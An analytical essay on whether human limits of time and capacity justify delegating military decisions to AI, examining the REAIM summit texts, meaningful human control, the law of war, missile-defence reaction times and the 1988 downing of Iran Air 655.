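# Human limits of time and capacity as an argument for delegating military decisions to AI

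## The argument and the limits it rests on

Armed forces already let machines carry out parts of the use of force, from shooting down incoming missiles to sorting surveillance images. Officials, officers and scholars commonly justify this by arguing that people are too slow, or too few, to make certain decisions in war, and that machines should therefore make them. In this debate, delegation means letting a machine carry out a step in the use of force that a person would otherwise decide. It can happen formally, through an order or a switch on a console, or in practice, when the person whose job is to decide does little more than agree with the machine.

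The argument often starts from the speed and data volume of modern war. According to the Common Dreams opinion piece *Robot Generals* (2020), US strategists say that commanders can hardly keep track because sensors produce a flood of data and battles that once lasted days may now last hours or minutes. Sometimes the argument is a more personal comparison, as when Bruce Jette, a US Army acquisitions officer quoted in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, said of a targeting system for tanks, "It's a lot faster than me." The 2023 Call to Action of REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI, also mentions human limitations, but in a sentence about oversight.

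### The argument step by step

Written out, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone must do a military task within a given time, or at a given volume.
2. People cannot do it within that time or at that volume.
3. A machine can do it well enough.
4. Leaving it undone is unacceptable.
5. Therefore a machine should do it.

The conclusion follows only if premise 2 covers every arrangement open to the people concerned. If one officer cannot do the task but three could, or one could with a better display, then people can do it and the conclusion does not follow. The word "task" must also mean the same thing throughout the argument. Suppose an officer cannot work out in ten seconds whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, while a machine can match the aircraft's speed and heading to a stored profile in one second. Those are different tasks. If the situation requires only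 the matching, the officer may be able to do that as well, but if it requires working out whether the aircraft is hostile, the machine has not done so.

Premise 1 is false when nobody needs the task done that fast or that often. A ship's crew can't change when an incoming missile will arrive, but a headquarters that wants a hundred targets by evening chose that number and can choose another. The premise is harder to judge when a rival's machines set the deadline. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, discussed this case with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025. He recalled that Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, had asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made worse decisions but made them faster. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) traces this worry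 to Jürgen Altmann, who wrote in 2004 that autonomous weapons would create "strong pressures for fast attack" if both opponents had them.

In a race of that kind, premise 1 is true for each side because the other side has already accepted the conclusion. Neither military can safely slow down alone, though in principle both could slow down together. Scharre finds a speed limit on warfare appealing but admits he does not know how anyone would apply one. Stock exchanges halt trading when fast algorithms make prices spiral, but armies have no equivalent, and he fears a "flash war" that escalates before anyone can stop it.

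In premise 2, "cannot" may mean that a person is physically unable to respond in time, or that the person can respond in time but only badly. The article in Scientific American concerns the second meaning. It cites a century of psychological research for the claim that people who think for less than a minute overlook contradictory information, suppress doubt and invent intentions. The minute seems to be a rule of thumb, since no single threshold could fit every kind of decision. Supporters of delegation can take this research as a reason to hand quick decisions to machines. The article instead takes it as a reason for alarm that militaries want to fight at such speeds. The research does not resolve this disagreement, which is about whether the decisions have to be made that quickly.

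Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, cites predictions going back to the 1960s that human performance would matter much less in combat, and judges reports of human obsolescence exaggerated. This history is a reason to ask for evidence in each new case, but it does not show that the present claims are wrong.

Most of the technical dispute concerns premise 3. Speed alone does not satisfy it, since a machine can meet a deadline and still be wrong. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, stresses that trained models' performance drops without warning in conditions unlike their training data, and that a targeting algorithm moved to a new environment will produce confident but wrong outputs. Adversaries can cause such failures deliberately, for instance by corrupting the data. Deptula, however, contends in *An operational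 perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons* that with responsible design, suitable control measures and experienced operators, these weapons can make the use of force more ethical. Hitoshi Nasu and Christopher Korpela, who teach at the US Military Academy, take a similar view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*. They regard unreliability as a technical problem with technical solutions, and imagine swarms that would break off an attack when their sensors detect civilians.

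These are mostly claims about what good engineering could achieve, and for some tasks nobody can check them. Scharre's example is VRYAN, a Soviet system of the 1980s meant to predict a surprise American attack from signs such as the stocks in blood banks. KGB agents, who had incentives to send in reports, filled it with bogus data. Even with better data, engineers could not test such a predictor the way they test a self-driving car on roads, because they have no set of surprise attacks to test it on.

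Whether a machine decides well enough depends on what it is compared with. A machine that outperforms an officer who has ten seconds may do far worse than the same officer with ten minutes. Comparing it with the hurried officer is fair if the deadline is real, but favours the machine if someone chose the deadline. US Marine Corps doctrine gives a reason to doubt any such comparison. As quoted in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, it holds that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation" but also requires recognising what kind of problem one faces.

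Premise 4 fails whenever doing nothing is tolerable. In 1983 the Soviet lieutenant colonel Stanislav Petrov saw a warning that five American nuclear missiles were on their way, and protocol required him to report it. He reasoned that a real attack would not consist of five missiles, so he did not report an attack. The warning was false, and inaction was the best choice. For a crew under fire, by contrast, inaction may mean death. This difference helps explain why, as Air & Space Forces Magazine notes, most people in the debate find autonomy more acceptable for defending an air base or an aircraft carrier. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, applies lethal autonomous weapons to three missions: engaging critical targets, protection and terrain denial. Premise 4 is easiest to defend for protection. A commander who lets a critical target escape loses what may be an important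 opportunity, but can usually wait.

### Too little time, or too much to do

The argument changes a good deal depending on whether premise 2 refers to a limit of time or of capacity. A time limit exists when a person cannot perceive, judge and act within the seconds or minutes available. A capacity limit exists when a person or staff cannot handle the number of targets, vehicles or data items, however quickly they can make any single decision.

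An officer faces a time limit if a missile will hit the ship in 30 seconds and it takes 45 seconds to read the radar track, rule out a friendly aircraft and order fire. A second officer would not help much, because each step depends on the one before. An analyst faces a capacity limit if 300 surveillance images arrive each day and each takes ten minutes to review. One analyst can review only 60 images in a ten-hour shift, but five analysts could review all 300.

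Let *t* be the time a person needs for one decision, *T* the time available, *N* the number of decisions and *s* the number of staff. People face a time limit when *t* > *T* and a capacity limit when *N* × *t* > *s* × *T*. Hiring raises *s*, which relieves a capacity limit but not a time limit. A slower pace, meaning fewer items per day or more days for the same items, also relieves a capacity limit. It does not relieve a time limit set by an incoming weapon, because the defender does not control the weapon's speed.

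The formula assumes that work divides neatly among people, which it rarely does. Scharre observes that no commander could give orders directly to 10,000 soldiers, and that armies have squads, platoons and companies mainly because human cognition is limited. Armed forces have long solved capacity problems by delegating to other people. He expects swarms of drones to coordinate without those layers.

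A capacity limit can also look like a time limit. Suppose the five analysts now receive 3,000 images a day and their commander insists that they clear them all, which leaves one minute per image. The analysts do lack time to check, but the shortage comes from the volume, and the commander could end it by asking for fewer images. In a large missile attack, by contrast, the enemy chooses both the speed and the number of missiles, so the defenders may face both limits at once.

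People often give two other reasons for autonomy alongside the limits of human time and capacity. The first is that an enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely piloted drone, which cuts off even an operator who has only one drone to control and plenty of time to decide. Sauer cites reporting from 2012 on the need for secure datalinks, and a link that survives jamming would remove this reason for autonomy without making anyone quicker. The second is that fear and fatigue can lead soldiers to make mistakes. A frightened or exhausted soldier may choose badly even with one target in view and plenty of time, so an argument from human error would support using machines even in a slow war. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has built a case for autonomy partly on such failings.

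### Thomas Adams and the decline of human decisions

Thomas K. Adams, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, combined the points about speed and numbers in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001), published in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. He had specialised in military intelligence and served from Vietnam to Bosnia, according to a book's *About the Contributors* page. *May the Smartest Machine Win* (Kurzweil, 1993) had already expressed the general idea by tying the future of warfare to the exponential growth of computing power.

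Adams begins with "human space", Robert J. Bunker's term for the battlefield that human senses can perceive. For most of history, he writes, war consisted of people running, dodging and throwing things at enemies they could see and hear. Radar began to change that by letting crews fire on targets they saw as green images. The US Navy's Phalanx gun went further, since it can search for a threat, evaluate it, engage it and assess the kill by itself. Adams saw another major advance in mid-2000, when the Senate Armed Services Committee added $246.3 million to a defence bill to speed up work on unmanned combat systems. The committee wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned within ten years, and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen.

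*Aviation Week and Space Technology* brought the core of his case to a wider audience in December 2001, in a report that a forum user, I. M. Esperto (2001), reposted for fellow pilots. According to the report, Adams argued that coming weapons would be so fast, small and numerous that the battlefield would become too complex for humans to direct. The weapons' speed strains the limit on human time and their number strains the limit on human capacity, and Adams combines the two into one conclusion about complexity. For premise 3 he relied on the growth of computing. He argued that machines would soon search out targets, help with attack decisions, select munitions and report the results, and that the difference between helping to decide and deciding alone "is a matter of programming".

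Letting a machine fire without approval may indeed take only a change in the code. But premise 3 claims that the machine would then decide well enough, and removing the approval step does not show that. Adams was also largely forecasting, and a prediction that people will lose control of a decision does not by itself show that they ought to give it up. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes his suggestion that later generations may see tactical warfare as "properly the business of machines".

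The argument has a mixed record as a forecast. The services came nowhere near meeting the Senate committee's targets for 2010 and 2015. Scharre told Rodriguez in 2025 that tens of thousands of drones were flying at the front in Ukraine, most still under remote control, and that he expected large-scale machine-speed warfare to take decades more.

### Weapons, advice and the loop

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Saxon's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016) gives nearly the same definition and adds that navies have arguably had such weapons for decades, depending on how one reads the specifications. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the campaign group PAX, emphasizes that these systems apply force in response to sensor inputs instead of direct human input. An ordinary military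 drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a human pilots it from a distance and controls any use of its weapons (Scharre and Horowitz, *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2015).

A decision-support system is software that sorts data, proposes targets or recommends actions while a person formally decides. One example is Thunderforge, a Pentagon project for AI-assisted planning. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, published by the peace organisation Project Ploughshares, criticises the ambition to make critical decisions at "machine speed", arguing that war is a human enterprise of judgement and politics. Another difficulty is that no person decides at machine speed, so the human decision either slows the system down or becomes a formality.

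Officers and lawyers describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. With a person in the loop, the weapon attacks only after someone approves that attack. With a person on the loop, the weapon attacks unless someone stops it. With people out of the loop, which Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology calls "off the loop", no one can approve or stop an attack after activating the system. One weapon may allow more than one of these arrangements. For example, a warship's air defences can have an automatic mode that the crew switches on when missiles may be coming.

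A time limit first rules out requiring a person to approve every shot. Having the person supervise from "on the loop" saves time, but they must still notice an error and intervene before the weapon fires. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that such oversight collapses in realistic conditions because decision windows are short and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves. Automation bias can occur without time pressure, and Scharre gives the example of early Tesla drivers who trusted Autopilot too much, some of whom died. Time pressure probably makes it worse, since hurried people skip checks. Computer Weekly doubts that even hands-on operators will keep complete control once faster decisions and deference to machines combine.

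Critics of autonomy therefore tend to ask for more than a person at a console. They ask for meaningful human control, which requires that people have enough understanding, time and power to intervene to really control the use of force. Sauer wants states to make it a binding legal obligation. Wood disputes the strong version, which would permit only systems that involve a human during the attack. He argues that people can keep control by fixing the operational constraints and targeting parameters beforehand. If he is right, some time limits matter much less, since a person who cannot judge in 30 seconds may have had a month to decide where and against what the weapon may fire. His approach works best when the assumptions made during that month still hold during the attack.

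### What the law asks, and who answers

The law of war places three duties on those who plan and carry out attacks. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, which are practicable steps to verify targets and spare civilians, including calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

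Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, notes that commanders must make these judgements in good faith, on the information available at the time, even under uncertainty and time pressure. So a rushed officer does not break the law merely by not knowing what an hour's study would have shown. This weakens the argument that, because people cannot decide perfectly in time, only a machine could decide lawfully. It does little to excuse a headquarters short of analysts, however, because a commander who cannot verify a target can often decline to strike it.

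When an attack goes wrong, a person or state is legally liable if a court or another body can impose consequences on them under some rule. Someone is morally answerable if they can fairly be asked to justify what happened and to take blame for it. Either can exist without the other. For example, a state may owe compensation for a strike in which no individual behaved badly, and an officer who broke no rule may still owe the survivors an explanation.

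Nasu and Korpela deny that autonomy leaves a gap in accountability, because people decide whether to arm the systems and where to use them, and each state remains accountable for those choices. That is a fair reply about state liability, but it does less to identify an individual who knew enough and had enough time to be answerable for a particular death, which is the worry behind the phrase "responsibility gap". Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, adds that fear and imperfect memory have always made human decisions under fire opaque, and that AI systems can leave a fuller record of the information considered. But Filler distinguishes that record from accountability, which rests on a human who must answer for the consequences.

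## What the REAIM Call to Action says about human limitations

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries held the first REAIM summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The Dutch government put attendance at about 2,000 delegates from governments, businesses, universities, think tanks and civil society. Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies writes in *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) that the Dutch and South Koreans wanted a broader discussion than the existing talks on lethal autonomous weapons.

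The governments present agreed on a Call to Action of 25 short paragraphs. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an expert commission that the Dutch government launched at the summit, counts 58 endorsing states. They included the United States and China, as Harjani and his colleague Mei Ching Liu note in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Endorsing the text creates no legal duty. The states mostly "recognise", "acknowledge" and "invite" in it, and they set up no procedure for checking what anyone does afterwards.

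### Paragraph 12 and the paragraphs around it

In paragraph 12, the endorsing states reiterate the importance of "appropriate safeguards and human oversight" when militaries use AI, and say they do so "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities".

The argument for delegation rests on two human limits, time and capacity. Paragraph 12 supplies at most one premise of that argument, that people cannot do certain things fast enough or cannot do enough of them. The states do not say that a machine would do those things well enough, or that leaving them undone would be unacceptable, so paragraph 12 alone does not establish that a machine should decide.

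It is also unclear whose limits the states meant. Most obviously, they could mean those of the person overseeing the system, who may have too little time or too many screens to monitor. But "capacities" could also mean an organisation's expertise, since paragraph 18 mentions capacity-building through research and training. A defence ministry with only two engineers who understand machine learning also has a constraint in capacities, but it can fix that by hiring. The states also do not distinguish between a deadline imposed by an incoming missile and one chosen by a commander.

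Several other paragraphs affect how to interpret this one. In paragraph 6, the states promise to try to keep people "responsible and accountable" for decisions that involve AI. In paragraph 8, they recognise that a military may be at a disadvantage if it adopts AI too late, and may cause inadvertent harm if it adopts AI before enough research and testing. According to paragraph 13, personnel who use AI should sufficiently understand the systems and the possible consequences of using them, which requires training in how far to rely on them. In paragraph 21, the states support more research, especially on how people and machines can share work (human-machine teaming).

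### Two readings

Paragraph 12 can be read as a concession that a state owes only as much oversight as a person can manage at the machine's speed, because officers cannot do the impossible. On this reading, if an officer has ten seconds, ten seconds of oversight is appropriate, and software has to do the rest.

The Call to Action's point about human limitations can also be read as a design requirement. Because people are slow and few, a state that wants human oversight must build systems that a small number of people can oversee at human speed. Human Rights Watch makes this kind of demand when it asks that systems stay within human cognitive capacity.

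Suppose a border unit uses software that flags 120 vehicles an hour as suspicious, and an officer needs two minutes to judge each one, or 30 an hour. If paragraph 12 is a concession, one officer can judge 30 vehicles and accept the software's assessment of the other 90. If it is a design requirement, the unit must assign four officers or set the software to flag no more than 30 vehicles an hour.

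Both readings are ordinary English, because "bearing in mind" a fact means taking account of it, without specifying how. A hospital manager who asks nurses to check on every patient, "bearing in mind that only two of you are on tonight", is probably allowing them to check less often. An architect whose client asks for fire exits, "bearing in mind that some residents use wheelchairs", should add ramps rather than leave out exits.

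Several passages support the concession. The word "appropriate" lets the amount of oversight vary with the situation. The states also mention safeguards alongside oversight, so a government could argue that an automatic safeguard, such as a boundary the weapon cannot cross, makes up for oversight that nobody has time to give. The warning in paragraph 8 about late adoption also supports the concession, because a military that slows its systems to a human pace may fear falling behind. In their preamble, the states praise AI for making use of "previously unimaginable quantities of data", which people could not read by themselves. Kajsa Ollongren, then the Dutch defence minister, said at the summit that AI makes possible "faster, better-informed decisions", provided the right frameworks and legislation are in place.

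On the other side, the states want to *ensure* oversight, and reducing it would be a strange way to do that. They also "reiterate" its importance, which suggests they considered it already agreed. It would be odd to reaffirm a commitment and partly withdraw it in the same sentence. Paragraph 13 supports the same reading, since a user's understanding of a system is of little use without time to apply it. The research on human-machine teaming in paragraph 21 makes most sense if states expect to improve how people and machines work together, instead of accepting whatever oversight is left over.

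I think paragraph 6 would be the strongest evidence for the design requirement if it were a little more specific.

If people have only ten seconds for oversight, they remain accountable for decisions they had no real chance to examine. GC REAIM holds that accountable people need enough knowledge of the relevant facts, the moral considerations and the consequences of their actions. A supporter of the concession can answer that the accountable person is the commander, who had days to think before switching the system on. The strength of that answer depends on how well the commander could foresee the particular attack, and paragraph 6 sets no standard for that.

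The document as a whole fits the design requirement reading somewhat better, but it does not exclude the concession reading. Its 58 endorsing governments, which have very different armed forces, could endorse it without choosing between the two, and no court or committee is responsible for choosing for them.

The choice matters most when the limit is human capacity or a deadline that commanders set themselves. When the enemy sets the deadline, the design requirement amounts to restricting where, when and against what people may use a fast system, and many who favour the concession would also accept those restrictions.

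Ingvild Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, quotes the half of paragraph 12 about human oversight but leaves out the qualifier. She uses the quotation, along with commitments from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and from a US declaration, to show that human control has become a recognised principle. The quotation is accurate, but without the qualifier the commitment looks firmer than it is. The qualifier would also have suited her wider argument that military practice has made a reduced form of human control seem "appropriate".

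Bode also asks states to specify what they want the human to achieve. She lists goals from the international debate: keeping someone accountable, correcting the system's mistakes, acting as a fail-safe in an emergency, protecting human dignity, and deliberately slowing decisions down. Whether human slowness is a limitation depends on the goal. A slow person is poorly suited to stopping a fast weapon in an emergency. But if a state includes a person to slow decisions down, that slowness is useful, and engineering it away would defeat the purpose.

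### What later texts did with the clause

The Blueprint for Action that 63 states endorsed in Seoul in September 2024 dropped the qualifier. REAIM (2024) divides the contents of paragraph 12 among several items, none of which mentions constraints of time or capacity. One concerns safeguards against malfunctions and bias. Another calls for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. Under a third, relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust what the systems produce.

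The states also took a firmer position on responsibility. In 2023 they promised to work towards keeping humans responsible, and in 2024 they affirmed that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines". By dropping the qualifier about human limits, they removed the clearest support for reading those limits as a concession. But they kept the word "appropriate", which a government can still use to argue for less human involvement at high speed.

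The commission's report followed in September 2025. Its 17 commissioners, chaired by Byung-se Yun, did not repeat the 2023 qualifier in their guiding principles or core recommendations, but they addressed the problem behind it. GC REAIM warns that the speed and complexity of AI may reduce people to "mere rubber stampers". The commissioners accept that the need for oversight varies with the task, and point out that some older weapons already operate with little or no human oversight.

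Their remedies mostly fit the design requirement. They want developers to find and reduce risks early, instead of leaving them to end-users "who may have limited capacity to resolve systemic flaws". That phrase is the closest they come to the language of paragraph 12, and they use limited human capacity as a reason to give work to other people, who have more time and expertise. They also want training, and design features that strengthen users' understanding.

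The report describes four design techniques that make this more concrete:

- People set the goals and keep the morally significant decisions, while the machine works out specific actions.
- Designers fix moral boundaries in advance, and the system cannot act outside them.
- The system shows operators signals or evidence that count against its own output, so that they can question or override it.
- The system recognises "hard choices", where no option is clearly better, and passes them to a person.

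How much each technique helps depends on which limit people face. Boundaries fixed in advance, like the prior control that Nathan Wood defends, can work even if nobody has time to think during an attack. Passing hard choices to a person mainly relieves a capacity limit. If only five cases in a hundred are hard, one officer may be able to handle them, provided the software can identify them. Evidence against the system's output is useful only to an operator with time to look at it. The commissioners recommend that technique "when operationally viable", which may exclude the fastest engagements.

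The third REAIM summit was held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026 and produced Pathways to Action. Pathways to Action states that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". It lists "human factors such as training and fatigue" among the factors that determine the appropriate "nature and degree" of human involvement, along with the operational context, the function, and the risks and benefits.

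The wording no longer mentions time and volume, and refers instead to the condition of the operator. A military can improve training by running more exercises and reduce fatigue by letting a crew sleep, but no amount of rest will allow a person to study a radar track in half a second.

In another respect, the 2026 wording is more favourable to delegation than the 2023 wording. In 2023 the states did not specify what followed from human limits. Human factors now help determine how much human involvement is appropriate, so a government could argue that a crew's exhaustion justifies leaving more to the machine. It could equally argue that the crew needs relief. The sentence about supporting human judgement favours the second argument, but it covers only decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons.

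Other paragraphs in the Pathways fit the design requirement better. The states call for a structured period of training and familiarisation before operational use, and invite industry to address problems in user interface design. They also want states and individuals to remain accountable for omissions as well as actions, and to avoid "accountability gaps". An omission could be a headquarters' failure to assign enough people to check a system's output, although the states do not give that example.

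### Nuclear weapons: little time and no delegation

The states that endorsed the 2024 Blueprint called it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the launch order to the warnings and assessments that a leader relies on.

A leader who hears that nuclear missiles are on their way may have only minutes before they land. If lack of time alone justified delegation, the decision on how to respond would be one of the first to hand over. The endorsing states decided against delegating it, and the argument for delegation relies on two weak premises here. One is that a machine would decide well enough, which nobody can properly test, as with the Soviet VRYAN system. The other is that holding fire is unacceptable, which is doubtful because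 a country whose weapons would survive a first strike can retaliate later.

This example shows that a time limit is not enough on its own to justify delegation. One also has to ask how much harm a mistake would do and whether the person can safely wait. The example does not show that delegation is wrong in missile defence, because a leader can make some sort of decision in ten minutes, while a gunner cannot make any decision about a missile that is half a second away. The consequences of error are also very different, since a mistaken nuclear launch could start a nuclear war.

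AI could also lengthen or shorten the time available for decisions. GC REAIM suggests that faster data processing might extend early warning and give leaders longer to think, which would ease the time limit without delegating the decision to AI. But if AI speeds up military operations, nuclear powers may fear losing their arsenals in a rapid attack and feel pressure to strike first.

China did not endorse the Blueprint in September 2024, but that does not show that it rejects the basic principle of human control. Two months later, the leaders of China and the United States agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, though RSIS notes that they signed no formal agreement.

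The commission went further and recommended an agreement "at a legally binding level". It weakened this by also accepting national policy declarations, which are usually not legally binding. It counted France, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as already committed to human control, but the documents it cited for this cover all of them except Russia.

The 2026 Pathways do not mention nuclear weapons. Harjani and Liu, writing for RSIS, find this unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. All of those states voted against a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear risk or abstained. That reluctance cannot fully explain the omission, because the United States endorsed the nuclear paragraph in 2024. The states in A Coruña did not retract that paragraph, and they described the Pathways as building on the two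 earlier texts. But a government that endorsed only the Pathways has made no express commitment on nuclear weapons.

### Who decides what is responsible

Critics trace the vagueness of these texts to the idea of "responsible AI" itself. *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, grew out of a session at the Hague summit. It argues that the phrase "responsible AI" lets states decide for themselves what counts as responsible. Participants agreed that people should keep control over the use of force, but not on what this required. The post quotes Vincent Boulanin and Dustin Lewis, who call the concept "more or less an empty shell", and Tobias Vestner and Juliette François-Blouin, who find the Call to Action "relatively unspecific regarding concrete measures". It also reports that many officials at the summit treated some states' uses of military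 AI as responsible and others' as automatically irresponsible.

Paragraph 12 supports this criticism, because one state could let a weapon choose targets for an hour without supervision, another could forbid it, and both could claim to have borne human limitations in mind. Elke Schwarz argued at the summit that responsibility should also include asking when not to use AI, particularly in decisions about life and death. The Call to Action does not list such cases. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations, similarly called at the third summit for laws in place of "unenforceable guidelines".

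The reply is that a broad text can bring in states that would never have signed a strict one. Harjani's 2025 commentary for RSIS partly supports this. He describes the Call to Action as very broadly framed and thinks a binding agreement may not come soon, if at all. In that case, controlling military AI may depend on norms that grow out of meetings like these. The Opinio Juris post acknowledges that others see such political declarations as "building blocks" for common standards, but responds that they may instead let states look active while avoiding legal rules.

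The record only partly supports the idea that governments endorse broad texts more readily than specific ones. The 2024 Blueprint was more specific than the Call to Action, yet endorsements rose from 58 to 63, although China endorsed the Call to Action and not the Blueprint. The 2026 Pathways contain still more detailed recommendations, and according to RSIS, only 40 of the 85 states at the summit had endorsed them by 26 February 2026. Neither the United States nor China was among the 40, even though the Pathways omit the nuclear paragraph.

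Harjani and Liu attribute the fall in endorsements to causes that have little to do with the wording. The summit took place later than planned and lost momentum, relations between the United States and China had deteriorated, and the United States and Europe disagreed over Greenland and other matters. They reject the suggestion that a rival process at the United Nations drew states away, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI. Given these other possible causes, the fall in endorsements is weak evidence about how governments respond to stricter language.

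Even if the reply is right, governments that endorsed paragraph 12 because each could read it in its own way have not endorsed either reading. Neither officials who want to leave more to machines nor campaigners who want to slow the machines down can cite that paragraph as evidence that 58 states support them.

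## Missile defence: seconds to decide

The case for delegation is oldest and strongest in missile defence, because an incoming missile's flight time limits how long defenders have to decide. In the Second World War, naval gunners followed enemy aircraft by hand, using sights that corrected for the target's movement. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles left them much less time, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021). In 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made missiles that flew low over the water, and navies grew worried that their defences reacted too slowly. Bode dates the first air defences with autonomous functions to the 1960s. The French Crotale entered service in 1978, the Soviet AK-630M in 1979 and the American Phalanx gun in 1980, all with fully automatic tracking and targeting.

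Officials still make the same argument about newer missiles. In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said that the speeds and reaction times involved left "no other answer" than artificial intelligence.

### How much time a crew has

The curve of the earth hides a missile flying a few metres above the sea until it is fairly close to the ship. Suppose the ship's radar first detects one at 20 kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, would arrive in about 67 seconds, and one travelling at 850 metres per second would arrive in about 24.

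The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. The radar needs a few seconds to establish a track, and the interceptor has to fly out and meet the missile at a safe distance. Let *D* be the distance at detection, *d* the distance at which the interceptor must hit, *v* the missile's speed, *u* the interceptor's average speed and *r* the time for tracking and launch. The time left for a decision is:

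(*D* − *d*) / *v* − *d* / *u* − *r*

Suppose the interceptor averages 800 metres per second and hits the missile at 2 kilometres, a flight of 2.5 seconds, and that tracking and launch take 8 seconds. The crew then has 60 − 2.5 − 8 seconds, or about 50, to decide whether to fire at the slower missile. It has about 11 seconds for the faster one, in which it could press a button but hardly question what the radar shows.

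A captain would also want time for a second shot if the first interceptor misses. The first attempt then has to come further out, say at 6 kilometres, which leaves the crew facing the fast missile about one second to decide. If someone has to approve the first shot, the ship in effect loses the chance to fire again if it misses.

Earlier detection can also give a crew more time, without delegation. A radar on an aircraft can detect missiles beyond the ship's horizon, and if it picks up the fast missile at 60 kilometres, the crew has almost a minute to decide on a single shot. But a ship can't count on having an aircraft overhead, and an enemy may fire from a coast much closer than that.

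### Who does what in each mode

Most air-defence weapons have a manual mode, with the operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, with the operator on the loop. Phalanx, which defends a ship at close range, has both. Aegis is a much larger system that connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Its current radar can reportedly track more than a hundred targets at once. Patriot is the US Army's land-based system against aircraft and missiles.

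| System and mode | Detection and tracking | Identification | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, manual | Machine | Crew, using the machine's data | Crew authorises |
| Phalanx, automatic | Machine | Machine, within preset limits | Machine, unless the crew stops it |
| Aegis, as the USS Vincennes used it in 1988 | Machine | Crew | Captain turns a key |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Machine | Machine classifies, crew checks | Crew authorises |
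| Patriot, automatic | Machine | Machine classifies, crew may check | Machine, unless the crew stops it |

These divisions are less firm in practice. Bode and Watts report that several close-in weapons in automatic mode take around six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it, so a person has only that long to notice a problem and stop the shot. They also argue that at such speeds a requirement of human approval can become just a brief chance to object.

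### Iran Air 655

In 1987, an Iraqi jet hit an American ship in the Gulf, the USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had watched the jet for an hour, and the captain had decided not to fire. The United States then gave its captains more freedom to shoot first. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard.

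Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the sequence, given here in Greenwich time and nautical miles:

- **06:47** The airliner takes off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft share. The Vincennes detects it 47 miles away.
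- **06:49 to 06:50** The crew starts sending radio warnings. An operator picks up an identification signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.
- **06:51** With the aircraft 28 miles away, the ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. Headquarters agrees, but wants a warning first.
- **06:52** The aircraft reaches 20 miles. Captain Will Rogers holds fire.
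- **06:53** A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, sends the last warning. Late in this minute, a crew member on the Vincennes starts reporting that the aircraft is descending.
- **06:54** Rogers turns the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet.

The aircraft had been climbing the whole time. The Aegis radar recorded this correctly, along with the airliner's civilian identification code. Aegis could not determine the type of aircraft, so the crew had to identify it themselves, and they did so incorrectly. The operator who reported the F-14 signal had left his equipment pointed at the area around Bandar Abbas, where it may have picked up a military plane on the ground.

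It is harder to explain why a crew member reported a descent when his own screen would have shown a climb. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress who expect an attack reject information that does not fit. Bode and Watts point to Aegis itself, which had automatically changed the airliner's track number. The old number now belonged to an American plane landing on a carrier, and Rogers did not know about the change. Both explanations could be true, since a tense crew is more likely to accept a wrong reading that confirms its fears.

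The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed on the report of a descent without looking at the console in front of him. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that this report "may have been pivotal", in which case a few seconds spent checking the screen might have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have settled the matter, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered and was low enough to attack either way. On his view, the crew would probably have fired even if they had known the correct altitude.

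Crist counted seven minutes and five seconds between detection and the decision to fire. Rogers knew about the aircraft for roughly four of those minutes and had less than one minute to make the final decision. He spent much of the time on a gun battle with Iranian boats. During the battle, one of his guns jammed and the ship heeled over in a hard turn at 30 knots.

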